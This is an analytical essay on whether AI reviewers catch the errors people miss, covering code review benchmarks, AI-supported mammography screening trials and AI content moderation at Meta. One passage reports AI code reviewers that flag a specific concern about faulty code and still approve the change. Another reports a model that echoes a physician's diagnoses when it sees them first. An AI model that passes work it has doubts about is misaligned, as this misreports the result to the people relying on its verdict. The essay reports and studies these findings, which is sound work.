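The benchmarks combine human and AI findings made separately. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when a person reads the AI's review first. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers with professional experience. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a ChatGPT review, generated using GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to include every planted issue but presented as automated.

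Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted issues, and ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% on average. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50%. They would have found about 71% if they had searched as hard as those working alone and if the issues developers find were independent of the ones in ChatGPT's reviews.

They did report more issues overall, an average of 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional ones 1.6. ChatGPT missed some serious bugs, including one where a program converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

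An incomplete review seems to have replaced part of the developers' own search instead of adding to it. Those who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone. Starting from the review didn't save time either. When the supplied review was complete, developers usually reported all of the planted issues, so they were willing to accept correct findings.

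The experiment was small. It found that ChatGPT's review made almost no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to twice the odds. The model is also old, and the longest program had 528 lines. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that showing reviewers the agent's comments before they start will get a team the 82.1% in the CRBugBench table. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code first and see the AI's review afterwards.

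### OpenAI's preference for precision

OpenAI's reviewer gives up some recall for precision, as mentioned earlier, so that programmers keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more, on average, than it costs. Its expected net value can be written as

$$p\,S-V-(1-p)\,F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is right, and $S$ is the loss avoided by catching a real bug. $V$ is what someone spends on checking the comment, whether or not it is right, and $F$ is the additional damage if it is wrong.

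Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 10 minutes. If catching the bug saves two hours, the comment is worth making if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 15 minutes, the comment needs at least an 80% chance. Some comments aren't worth making even when they're correct, and the researchers give the example of a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

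They recommend the opposite policy for the automated checks used in training a model to write code. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and can be over-sensitive, because their false alarms don't use up a programmer's patience.

The formula leaves out the chance that a person would have found the bug anyway. If people catch 90% of bugs of a certain kind, a comment about one saves an average of 12 minutes instead of two hours, and is worth making only if it has at least a 91% chance of being right. If people miss 90% of them, a 17% chance is enough. Multiplying $S$ by the share of bugs that people miss would turn OpenAI's formula into a rule for targeting those bugs, much like the flagging rule derived earlier.

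OpenAI's published results can't show what share of such bugs its reviewer catches, because they don't cover the bugs it misses. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, and after 53% of the comments on code written by people. How often authors change the code is only a rough measure of the reviewer's precision, since a programmer may act on a trivial comment or ignore a correct one.

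OpenAI's test of recall doesn't fill this gap, because its test set contains only issues that an earlier reviewer model raised and people then confirmed. It therefore excludes any bugs that the earlier model missed, and any that it reported but people wrongly dismissed.

Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests now need a follow-up bug fix. If the automated reviewer is the cause, it must be catching bugs that people would have let through. But they give no numbers, and the coding models were also improving, which could explain the drop.

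### Does precision cost the faults people miss?

A reviewer can make useful comments and still find very few of the bugs that escape people. *CR-Bench-v2* tested a commercial product, Google's Gemini Code Assist. AI judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it only by how often programmers liked its comments would have thought well of it.

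CRBugBench gives a more direct answer, because the researchers ran four models with two sets of instructions. The default was to report only important findings, and the alternative was to give a comprehensive list, ranked by severity. The table covers only the bugs that people had missed. A bug counts as found if it was among the first ten comments.

| Model | Found, default | Found, comprehensive | Comments per review |
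|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.6% | 55.6% | 2.7 → 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.8% | 57.8% | 3.6 → 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.8% | 55.2% | 2.8 → 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 70.2% | 6.8 → 10.8 |

Asking the first three models for only important findings made them leave out six or seven of every 100 bugs that people had missed. They left out about the same share of the bugs that people had caught, so the stricter instructions didn't disproportionately suppress the missed ones. Opus 5 made many more comments by default and gained little from being asked for more.

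The first three models made between 18 and 30 extra comments for each additional known bug they found. Under the assumptions above, the longer reviews are worth reading if an escaped bug causes more than about six to ten hours of work. Many bugs in important software cause far more work than that, and some of the other comments may point to real problems that nobody has recorded. For a small internal tool, OpenAI's preference for fewer comments is probably right.

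Sometimes a reviewer describes a possible problem and approves the change anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on changes that looked plausible but were wrong. In 163 reviews the model named a specific concern about how the code worked and still passed the change, while in 106 it raised no concern. The models may have treated the behaviour they flagged as something the issue didn't require. Either way, a team that reads only the verdict will miss some of the model's warnings.

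### Should coding agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most changes should not need human approval. It would remain for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person has to be legally accountable. The paper contains no new experiment. Its argument rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

Evidence from project histories suggests that human review catches a substantial share of the bugs that anyone ever finds. The CRBugBench researchers found about as many bugs in review comments as in later bug fixes, though the comparison is rough because they filtered the two sources differently. Monperrus, however, relies on research from 2013 and 2015 for the premise that human reviewers rarely find deep bugs, and later writing repeats the point. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), for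 example, cites a finding that only 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to possible defects, but a small share of comments can still include many bugs.

Monperrus also claims that agents can serve every goal of review at least as well as people. This is now plausible for finding bugs in open-source projects but doubtful for large private codebases, and the instruction-file results are evidence against it in cases where no test can settle who is right. Monperrus's evidence comes largely from older review systems and from benchmarks on which agents write fixes for already reported bugs, which is a different task from noticing unreported ones.

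People also use code review to ask questions and teach one another. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that more than 95% of agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked why the author had done something, discussed tests and explained how things worked. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's code suggestions and 16.6% of agents'. These findings describe how teams use agents today. Monperrus may be right that an agent could write good explanations if asked, but an explanation written for no particular reader doesn't ensure that a colleague has understood the code.

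Recent evidence mostly contradicts the paper's next premise, that people merely rubber-stamp code written by AI. The paper's citation for this premise is from 2015, before such code existed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study 32 people reviewing code that was either labelled as AI-written or unlabelled, and its title summarizes the result. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

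If lenient review were letting bad AI code through, the developers who submitted that code should have to fix it more often. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested this at one company. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They were busier in general, and bug fixes didn't clearly increase more than new features did. The researchers call this result only suggestive because they couldn't trace bug fixes to the changes that caused the bugs.

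Monperrus's stronger argument is that human review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. Trębacz and colleagues and the CRBugBench researchers start from the same concern. A shortage of reviewers is a reason to decide which changes need human review, but it doesn't show that the remaining human reviews are worthless.

The most important premise is that the bugs only people catch are becoming too few to justify looking for them. CRBugBench supports the trend. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-known older model in the comparison, missed 40.9% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, while Opus 5 missed 20.4%. The share missed halved in about five months, and newer models may have reduced it further. An Opus 5 review costs about $3, much less than a programmer's time, and takes about ten minutes, though Monperrus describes agent reviews as "instantaneous". Dropping human review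 of these open-source changes and relying on Opus 5 would still have let through about one in five of the bugs that people caught.

To catch bugs that one agent misses, Monperrus proposes running several agents and requiring them to agree before approving a change. Monperrus also co-wrote the N-version experiment described earlier, in which programs by different coding agents failed together almost four times as often as expected by chance. In CRBugBench, combining reviews from three different models raised the share of human-missed bugs found from 49.0%, with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, to 52.8%, at more than three times the cost, while switching to one better model raised it much more.

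Chenyang Yang and colleagues conclude that teams can skip human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. In practice this is close to Monperrus's position, since both keep people reviewing the risky changes. But those changes can be hard to recognise. An edit to an instruction file may be a single line of plain English that looks routine, yet it can change how agents behave throughout the project. This is also the kind of change on which agents repeated the fewest of the concerns that human reviewers raised.

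## In medicine, does AI catch what doctors miss?

Breast screening has a more regular check for misses than code review, where a missed bug is discovered only if somebody runs into it. In Sweden, women return for a scan every year or two, and doctors record the interval cancers that appear between scans. Researchers can therefore look back at thousands of scans that radiologists passed and see which women turned out to have cancer.

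The check isn't perfect. Moshina and colleagues found that many interval cancers could not have been seen at screening. Also, some misses never become interval cancers, because radiologists find the tumour at the next screening.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their scans read in one of two ways, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

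In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
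| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group had no more false alarms, as measured by specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial's main aim was to check that AI-supported reading was not much worse than the usual method. The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower (82 cases against 93), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The interval excludes a 20% increase, so the trial established non-inferiority. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are also consistent with no change or a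 small increase.

The interval cancers in the AI-supported group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), and fewer belonged to the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it came from finding cancers that would not have appeared before the next screening. The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If the AI-supported group had found 5.0 cancers per 1,000, like the control group, its sensitivity would have been about 76%.

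Some of these extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes a real benefit as more likely, since most of them were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. If AI mainly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer at the next round of screening in the women who had AI-supported reading.

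MASAI tested a whole workflow, not an AI trained on radiologists' misses. Its results can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. They also can't provide a rescue rate, because the radiologists saw the marks and nobody knows what they would have found without them. For most scans, the software replaced a second radiologist, so it could have matched the control group by finding only what a second radiologist usually finds.

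Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing whether AI catches cancers that radiologists miss. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the scan went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Any cancer that reached the conference through the AI alone was therefore one that both radiologists had cleared. Adding the AI as a third reader did better than ordinary double reading, so the AI was probably catching some cancers the radiologists had missed.

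### How many interval cancers does AI flag?

Researchers can also run AI on old scans and compare its scores for the cancers that radiologists found with its scores for interval cancers. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its top score, 10, to 880 of 949 cancers found at screening but only 122 of 305 interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made the same comparison for an older and a newer version of one product.

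| AI system | Top score, of cancers found at screening | Top score, of interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| BreastScreen Norway study | 92.7% | 40.0% |
| Version comparison, older version (1.7) | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Version comparison, newer version (2.1) | 93.5% | 44.5% |

Testing the two versions only on cancers that radiologists had found would show a clear improvement, but the newer version did no better on the cancers they had missed. Assuming both versions give the top score to a similar share of healthy women, this is the clearest example in medicine of an upgrade that improves the usual score without improving the rescue rate. In code review, by contrast, models that found more of the bugs people caught also found more of the bugs people missed.

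The newer version may have had little room to improve, though, since many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier scan. The study suggests that the accuracy of AI on its own may be reaching a plateau, because several systems score almost the same on Norwegian data. It also suggests that the remaining challenge may be how to combine AI with radiologists.

Some of the top scores may also reflect a different part of the breast from the one with the cancer, as in several of Moshina and colleagues' cases. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists checked for this in 429 interval cancers from southern Sweden and judged whether each cancer had been visible at screening.

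Google's system detected an even smaller share of interval cancers, 25.0%, when researchers tested it on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later and reported a sensitivity of 54.1% for the AI, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. The AI's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). Its sensitivity for interval cancers was less than half its sensitivity for all cancers, so the overall figure overstates the share of radiologists' misses that it would catch.

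False alarms limit how useful these flags are to a screening programme. In the BreastScreen Norway study, about 9% of the women without cancer also got the top score. Suppose radiologists have passed 10,000 women, of whom about 18 will develop an interval cancer, as in MASAI's control group. The AI would give its top score to about 7 of those 18 and to about 900 women without cancer. Doctors would have to look again at roughly 130 women for each interval cancer the AI flagged, and some of those cancers would still be invisible. A higher threshold would reduce this work but catch fewer cancers.

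### Are the same cases hard for doctors and AI?

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers from Australian screening, where two radiologists read every scan. Each woman had an earlier scan that both radiologists had called normal. Experts re-examined those scans and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed.

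The researchers tested two publicly available AI models, GMIC and GLAM, after further training on Australian mammograms. GMIC found 83.0% of the cancers that radiologists had missed and 89.5% of the others. GLAM found 79.8% and 87.3%, respectively. Both models therefore did modestly worse on the cancers that radiologists had missed.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding GMIC as a third reader could identify more than 82% of the cancers that double reading misses. This is probably far too optimistic. GMIC also found nearly 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier scans even when they knew about the tumour. It could hardly have done this from the earlier scans, so the researchers most likely gave it the later ones, on which radiologists had already found the cancer. If so, the first figure doesn't measure how many missed cancers GMIC would catch, and the much lower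 figures for interval cancers are a better guide.

The study is more useful as evidence that cancers radiologists find hard to locate are also harder for AI to detect. Two radiologists independently drew boxes around each tumour, and the researchers grouped the cases by how closely the boxes matched. GMIC found 95.5% of the cancers whose location the radiologists agreed on most closely, and still found 90.8% of those they agreed on least.

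One possible reason is that the missed cancers are in breasts that look normal overall. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a program that used only the image's general texture and density could hardly tell scans with missed cancers from healthy ones. They suggest that AI might help by inspecting small areas more closely than a radiologist who has formed a reassuring first impression.

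Further training on local scans helped most with the missed cancers. Before this training, GMIC found 68.5% of the missed cancers and 82.1% of the cancers that had shown only faint signs on the earlier scan, too slight to justify action. Afterwards it found 82.8% and 90.1%, so the gap narrowed from about 14 percentage points to 7. The training gave the missed cancers no extra weight. A hospital may therefore be able to improve an AI's performance on difficult cases just by training it on scans from its own machines and patients.

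Language models are newer to medicine, and researchers usually test them on vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians and language models on the same 2,133 vignettes. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary, the models' errors were more similar to one another than to the physicians' errors.

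This matches the pattern in Shi and colleagues' data, where two AI models shared more errors with each other than with people. It suggests that a hospital already using one language model would gain more from a physician's independent opinion than from a second model of similar accuracy. However, people and models can still share many errors, even if two models share more. The comparison also doesn't establish how often a model is right when a physician is wrong.

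AI could plausibly help diagnose rare diseases, because few physicians have seen them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) recorded specialists' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI system's suggestions. It reports a correction rate, the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected, and a misleading rate, the share of initially correct diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones. AI helped most with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, where physicians had done worst alone. Some of that benefit is expected, because there were more errors to correct. Physicians also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

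### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

If doctors and AI find different cases hard, a hospital could try to predict which of them to trust on each case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, built a system called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to do this. It is a practical version of learning to defer, but it leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and learns only when to use its verdict, so a hospital can add it to a product it can't retrain.

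CoDoC uses the diagnostic AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's verdict and the clinicians'. It uses past cases for which the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known, and learns at which scores the AI is more reliable than the clinicians. For example, it might accept the AI's verdict on scans with very low scores and the clinicians' verdict on scans with middling scores.

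On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with a third opinion when they disagreed. It missed cancers at the same rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues also report that CoDoC screened for tuberculosis more accurately than either clinicians or AI alone.

These are substantial gains, but they come from fewer false alarms and less reading, not from finding more of the cancers that radiologists miss. The researchers could have set the system to catch more cancers, with more false positives as a result. Even then, CoDoC would treat two scans with the same score alike. If radiologists regularly miss one kind of tumour that gets middling scores, CoDoC will keep sending them those scans unless they do worse than the AI on middling-score scans in general.

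Google DeepMind (2023) explored CoDoC in settings it describes as hypothetical. The researchers combined verdicts that clinicians and AI had already given, so the results don't reflect any change in how clinicians behave once they know an AI is handling the other cases.

### How contact with AI changes doctors' errors

Clinicians often see the AI's opinion before deciding, which can cause errors that would not show up in an audit of separate verdicts or in a simulation. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

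Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored an adjusted 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct 18.3 points less often. These averages appear to cover all six vignettes. If the whole loss came from the three with errors, the loss on those three was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for first-choice diagnosis.

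The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice harming the second. Still, the difference would have been smaller if physicians had reliably spotted the errors and ignored them. A hospital shouldn't assume that a training course will teach its staff to catch an AI's mistakes.

Doctors can also pay too little attention to AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model was better than 78% of them at telling diseased patients from healthy ones. Seeing the AI's assessment did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

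Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI handle the cases where it is confident and that clinicians see its advice on the rest only when they are unsure. This should keep some bad advice away from clinicians who don't need advice. But, like Amin and colleagues' method, it offers little help to a radiologist who has missed a tumour and feels sure the scan is normal, unless the AI is confident enough to handle the case itself.

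### When the AI sees the doctor's answer first

Clinicians can also influence the AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six vignettes and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering. The others answered first, then pasted their answers into the AI along with the case.

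The figures mentioned earlier come from this trial, in which a model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Each group had only 29 cases, so these percentages represent 14 cases and 1 case. But both groups contained the same vignettes, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a preprint of the study, reports that the researchers tried to prevent this by instructing the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. But those answers were already in the model's input, and they still affected its list. A more reliable method is to have the software save the model's verdict before giving the model the physician's answers.

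The model could repeat all of a clinician's diagnoses and still add the correct one the clinician had missed, because it listed five possible diagnoses and the clinicians listed only three. But a physician who sees all of their own suggestions in a second opinion may take this as confirmation, even though the model partly copied them.

Both ways of using the AI helped. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The last two overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

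HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which covers 52 clinical studies, also reports larger gains when clinicians see the case and the AI's output together than when they judge first. This seems to contradict Amoei and colleagues' advice that clinicians judge first or in parallel. The gains may be larger because the AI in these studies was often more accurate than the clinicians. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored 87% alone, so relying on it more would tend to raise physicians' scores.

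Relying more on the AI can raise average accuracy as long as the AI is better, but it gives up the chance to catch the AI's errors. It also leaves the hospital with no record of what clinicians would have decided alone, so it can't run a paired-error audit or tell whether the AI is catching clinicians' mistakes. Recording the clinician's and the AI's verdicts separately before combining them avoids both problems. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for this approach, drawing partly on an experiment in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 bowel lesions with and without AI advice.

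### What the trials of language models add up to

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten peer-reviewed studies, published by June 2025, that compared clinicians who used language models with clinicians who didn't. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to tell whether AI helped or harmed.

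Two other studies used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions. AI raised clinicians' scores by 4.9 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.1. But Wang and colleagues would expect the effect in a new setting to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it. The search for studies ended well before the current generation of models, so these results are little evidence of how much those models can help physicians.

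These averages don't show whether AI corrected the errors that mattered to patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial that measured patients' outcomes as well as clinicians' decisions. The AI tool improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. Many of the mistakes it prevented may have been ones patients would have recovered from anyway, and the harm from missing a serious disease can appear after a short trial ends.

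## In content moderation, does AI catch what moderators miss?

No test can show whether a moderator missed hate speech the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist missed a cancer. Moderators apply a written policy, and the right decision often depends on who wrote the post, who it is aimed at and what the words mean in that community. Two careful people can apply the same policy to the same post and disagree.

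A list of moderators' "errors" can mix three things. A missed violation is a post that a moderator left up even though it clearly breaks the policy, such as a threat that includes the target's home address. A wrongful removal is a post that a moderator took down even though the policy clearly allows it. In a contested case, people who know the policy and the context still disagree about whether the post should come down.

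An automated reviewer can correct missed violations and wrongful removals. When people disagree about a case, it can only agree with one side, and whether its decision counts as a correction or an error depends on whose judgement the evaluator chose as the reference standard.

### Ten comments judged three ways

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared three sets of judgements on ten real comments from the news portal AOL. OpenWeb, which runs AOL's comment sections, supplied the data. Two comments came from each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexually explicit content and doxxing (exposing someone's private details).

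OpenWeb's AI system first decided whether to publish each comment immediately or hold it for approval. A professional moderator then made the final decision. In a later survey, 863 registered users gave 8,588 judgements on whether the comments should stay up.

| | AI published | AI held for approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderator approved** | 4 | 1 |
| **Moderator blocked** | 3 | 2 |

The AI and the moderators disagreed about both hate speech comments, one doxxing comment, and one sexually explicit comment. They agreed about all the violent comments and personal attacks. Users were more lenient than the moderators and voted to keep comments up 66% of the time.

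The number of errors depends on whose judgement is the standard. If the moderators' decisions are the standard, the AI let through three of five violations, and its rescue rate is undefined because the moderators made no errors. If the majority of users is the standard, nine of the ten comments should have stayed up. By that standard, the moderators made six errors, blocking five comments that users would have kept and approving one that users would have removed. The AI made four errors and was right on three of the moderators' six, a rescue rate of 50%. Two of the user majorities were decided by fewer than ten votes.

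Barnoy reports that users agreed with the AI in 65% of judgements and with the moderators in 54%. These rates mostly reflect how lenient the AI and the moderators were. A system that published all ten comments would have agreed with users 66% of the time, slightly more often than the actual AI. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none and 1 is perfect), was only 0.19 between users and the AI, and 0.09 between users and the moderators.

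Users' reasons suggest that much of the disagreement was about how toxic a comment must be to be removed. In 35% of their decisions to keep a comment up, they accepted that it was toxic but didn't think it was bad enough to remove. In another 38%, they said it wasn't toxic at all. A more accurate AI can't resolve the first kind of disagreement, because users and moderators may agree that a comment is toxic and still disagree about whether to remove it.

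Ten comments are far too few to establish which categories the AI or the moderators handle badly. The AI's decision to publish wasn't final, since OpenWeb also sent those comments to a moderator. Only one moderator judged each comment, so the data can't show how often two moderators would have disagreed. Users saw only the text of each comment, without the thread or the article. The study is good evidence that the three parties applied different thresholds to these comments, but it can't establish whether the AI catches violations that moderators miss.

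### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta wants them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026.

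In Meta's early results, its AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It also caught twice as many posts soliciting sex as the review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. If the AI and the teams checked the same posts, the teams must have missed at least half of what the AI caught. Meta didn't publish how many of the scam flags were false alarms or how many scams still got through.

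Meta also reports that its AI stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each change looks harmless by itself, so a human reviewer could easily miss the takeover.

The average advantage is much smaller. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta as saying that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. If an AI finds twice as many violations as people in one category but only 10% more overall, it is probably much less useful, or even worse than people, in some other categories.

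Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often fails to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up, according to Harrison Dupré. The leaders of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Writing in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the plan's possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, but urge Meta to publish its test results.

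Reports of wrongful bans are weaker evidence about the new systems. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation and mentions a petition, signed by more than 60,000 users, that asks Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. One couple lost accounts with nearly a million followers, which they used to run an English-teaching business. But Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times asked about. In one case, hackers seized a community organiser's accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. The AI may have correctly identified the material but blamed the wrong person.

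Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta restricted the No Kings coalition, a Florida Senate candidate and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. These cases don't show whether a human moderator would have made the same mistakes.

### What an average leaves out

Meta's figures are compatible with very different rescue rates. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules and moderators catch 700 of them. An AI that finds 10% more would catch 770 of them. The table shows the largest and smallest possible overlap between the posts the AI catches and the posts moderators catch.

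| Violating posts | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 700 | 470 |
| Only moderators catch | 0 | 230 |
| Only the AI catches | 70 | 300 |
| Both miss | 230 | 0 |

With the greatest overlap, the AI catches 70 of the 300 violations that moderators miss, a rescue rate of 23%. With the least overlap, it catches all 300 but misses 230 that moderators would have caught. If the AI replaces the moderators, the platform catches 770 violations either way. If both check every post, they catch 770 with the greatest overlap and all 1,000 with the least, so the overlap determines whether keeping the moderators is worth the cost.

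The same is true of wrongful removals. If moderators wrongly remove 100 posts and the AI wrongly removes 87, all 87 could be among those 100, or none could.

Meta's average and its employees' complaints can therefore both be accurate. Suppose moderators make 100 wrongful removals, 80 in English and 20 in other languages. If the AI makes 47 in English and 40 in other languages, it makes 13% fewer in total but twice as many in other languages. Separate results for each language and type of violation would reveal this.

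Meta also hasn't explained in these statements how it decided what counted as a mistake. If its own policy staff decided, the 13% may partly reflect how often the AI's decisions match theirs in contested cases. heise reports that some employees consider Meta's performance measures inadequate, which Meta disputes.

Outsiders may learn more soon. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes an ongoing study that draws on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The study's most useful output would be a published record of human and AI verdicts on the same posts.

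### Which posts should people review?

A platform that keeps some moderators has to choose which posts to send them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to predict when a language model's moderation verdict is wrong. The language model answers a question about each post, such as whether it contains hate speech, with one of four codes: no, yes, not enough evidence, or policy unclear. The second model estimates the chance that the answer is right from the probabilities the language model assigned to the codes, its stated confidence and whether it chose one of the two inconclusive codes. If the estimate is below a threshold, a person reviews the post.

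In a test on English text, GPT-4o mini gave about 900 verdicts, of which 150 were wrong. The method escalated 148 verdicts, and the published scores imply that about 100 of those were wrong. Reviewing this sixth of the verdicts would therefore catch about two thirds of the errors. The best simpler method, which used only the gap between the model's two most probable answers, escalated 331 verdicts.

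Bachar and colleagues report that their method cut the expected cost from \$132 with the simpler method to \$38, but this overstates the saving. They calculate the cost as

$$C=c_{mis}M+(c_{rev}-c_{mis})E+c_{rev}U$$

Here $M$ is the number of wrong verdicts that nobody reviews, $E$ is the number of wrong verdicts that people review, and $U$ is the number of correct verdicts that people review unnecessarily. An uncaught error costs $c_{mis}$ and a review costs $c_{rev}$. The formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it leaves the error out of $M$ and also subtracts $c_{mis}$ for it.

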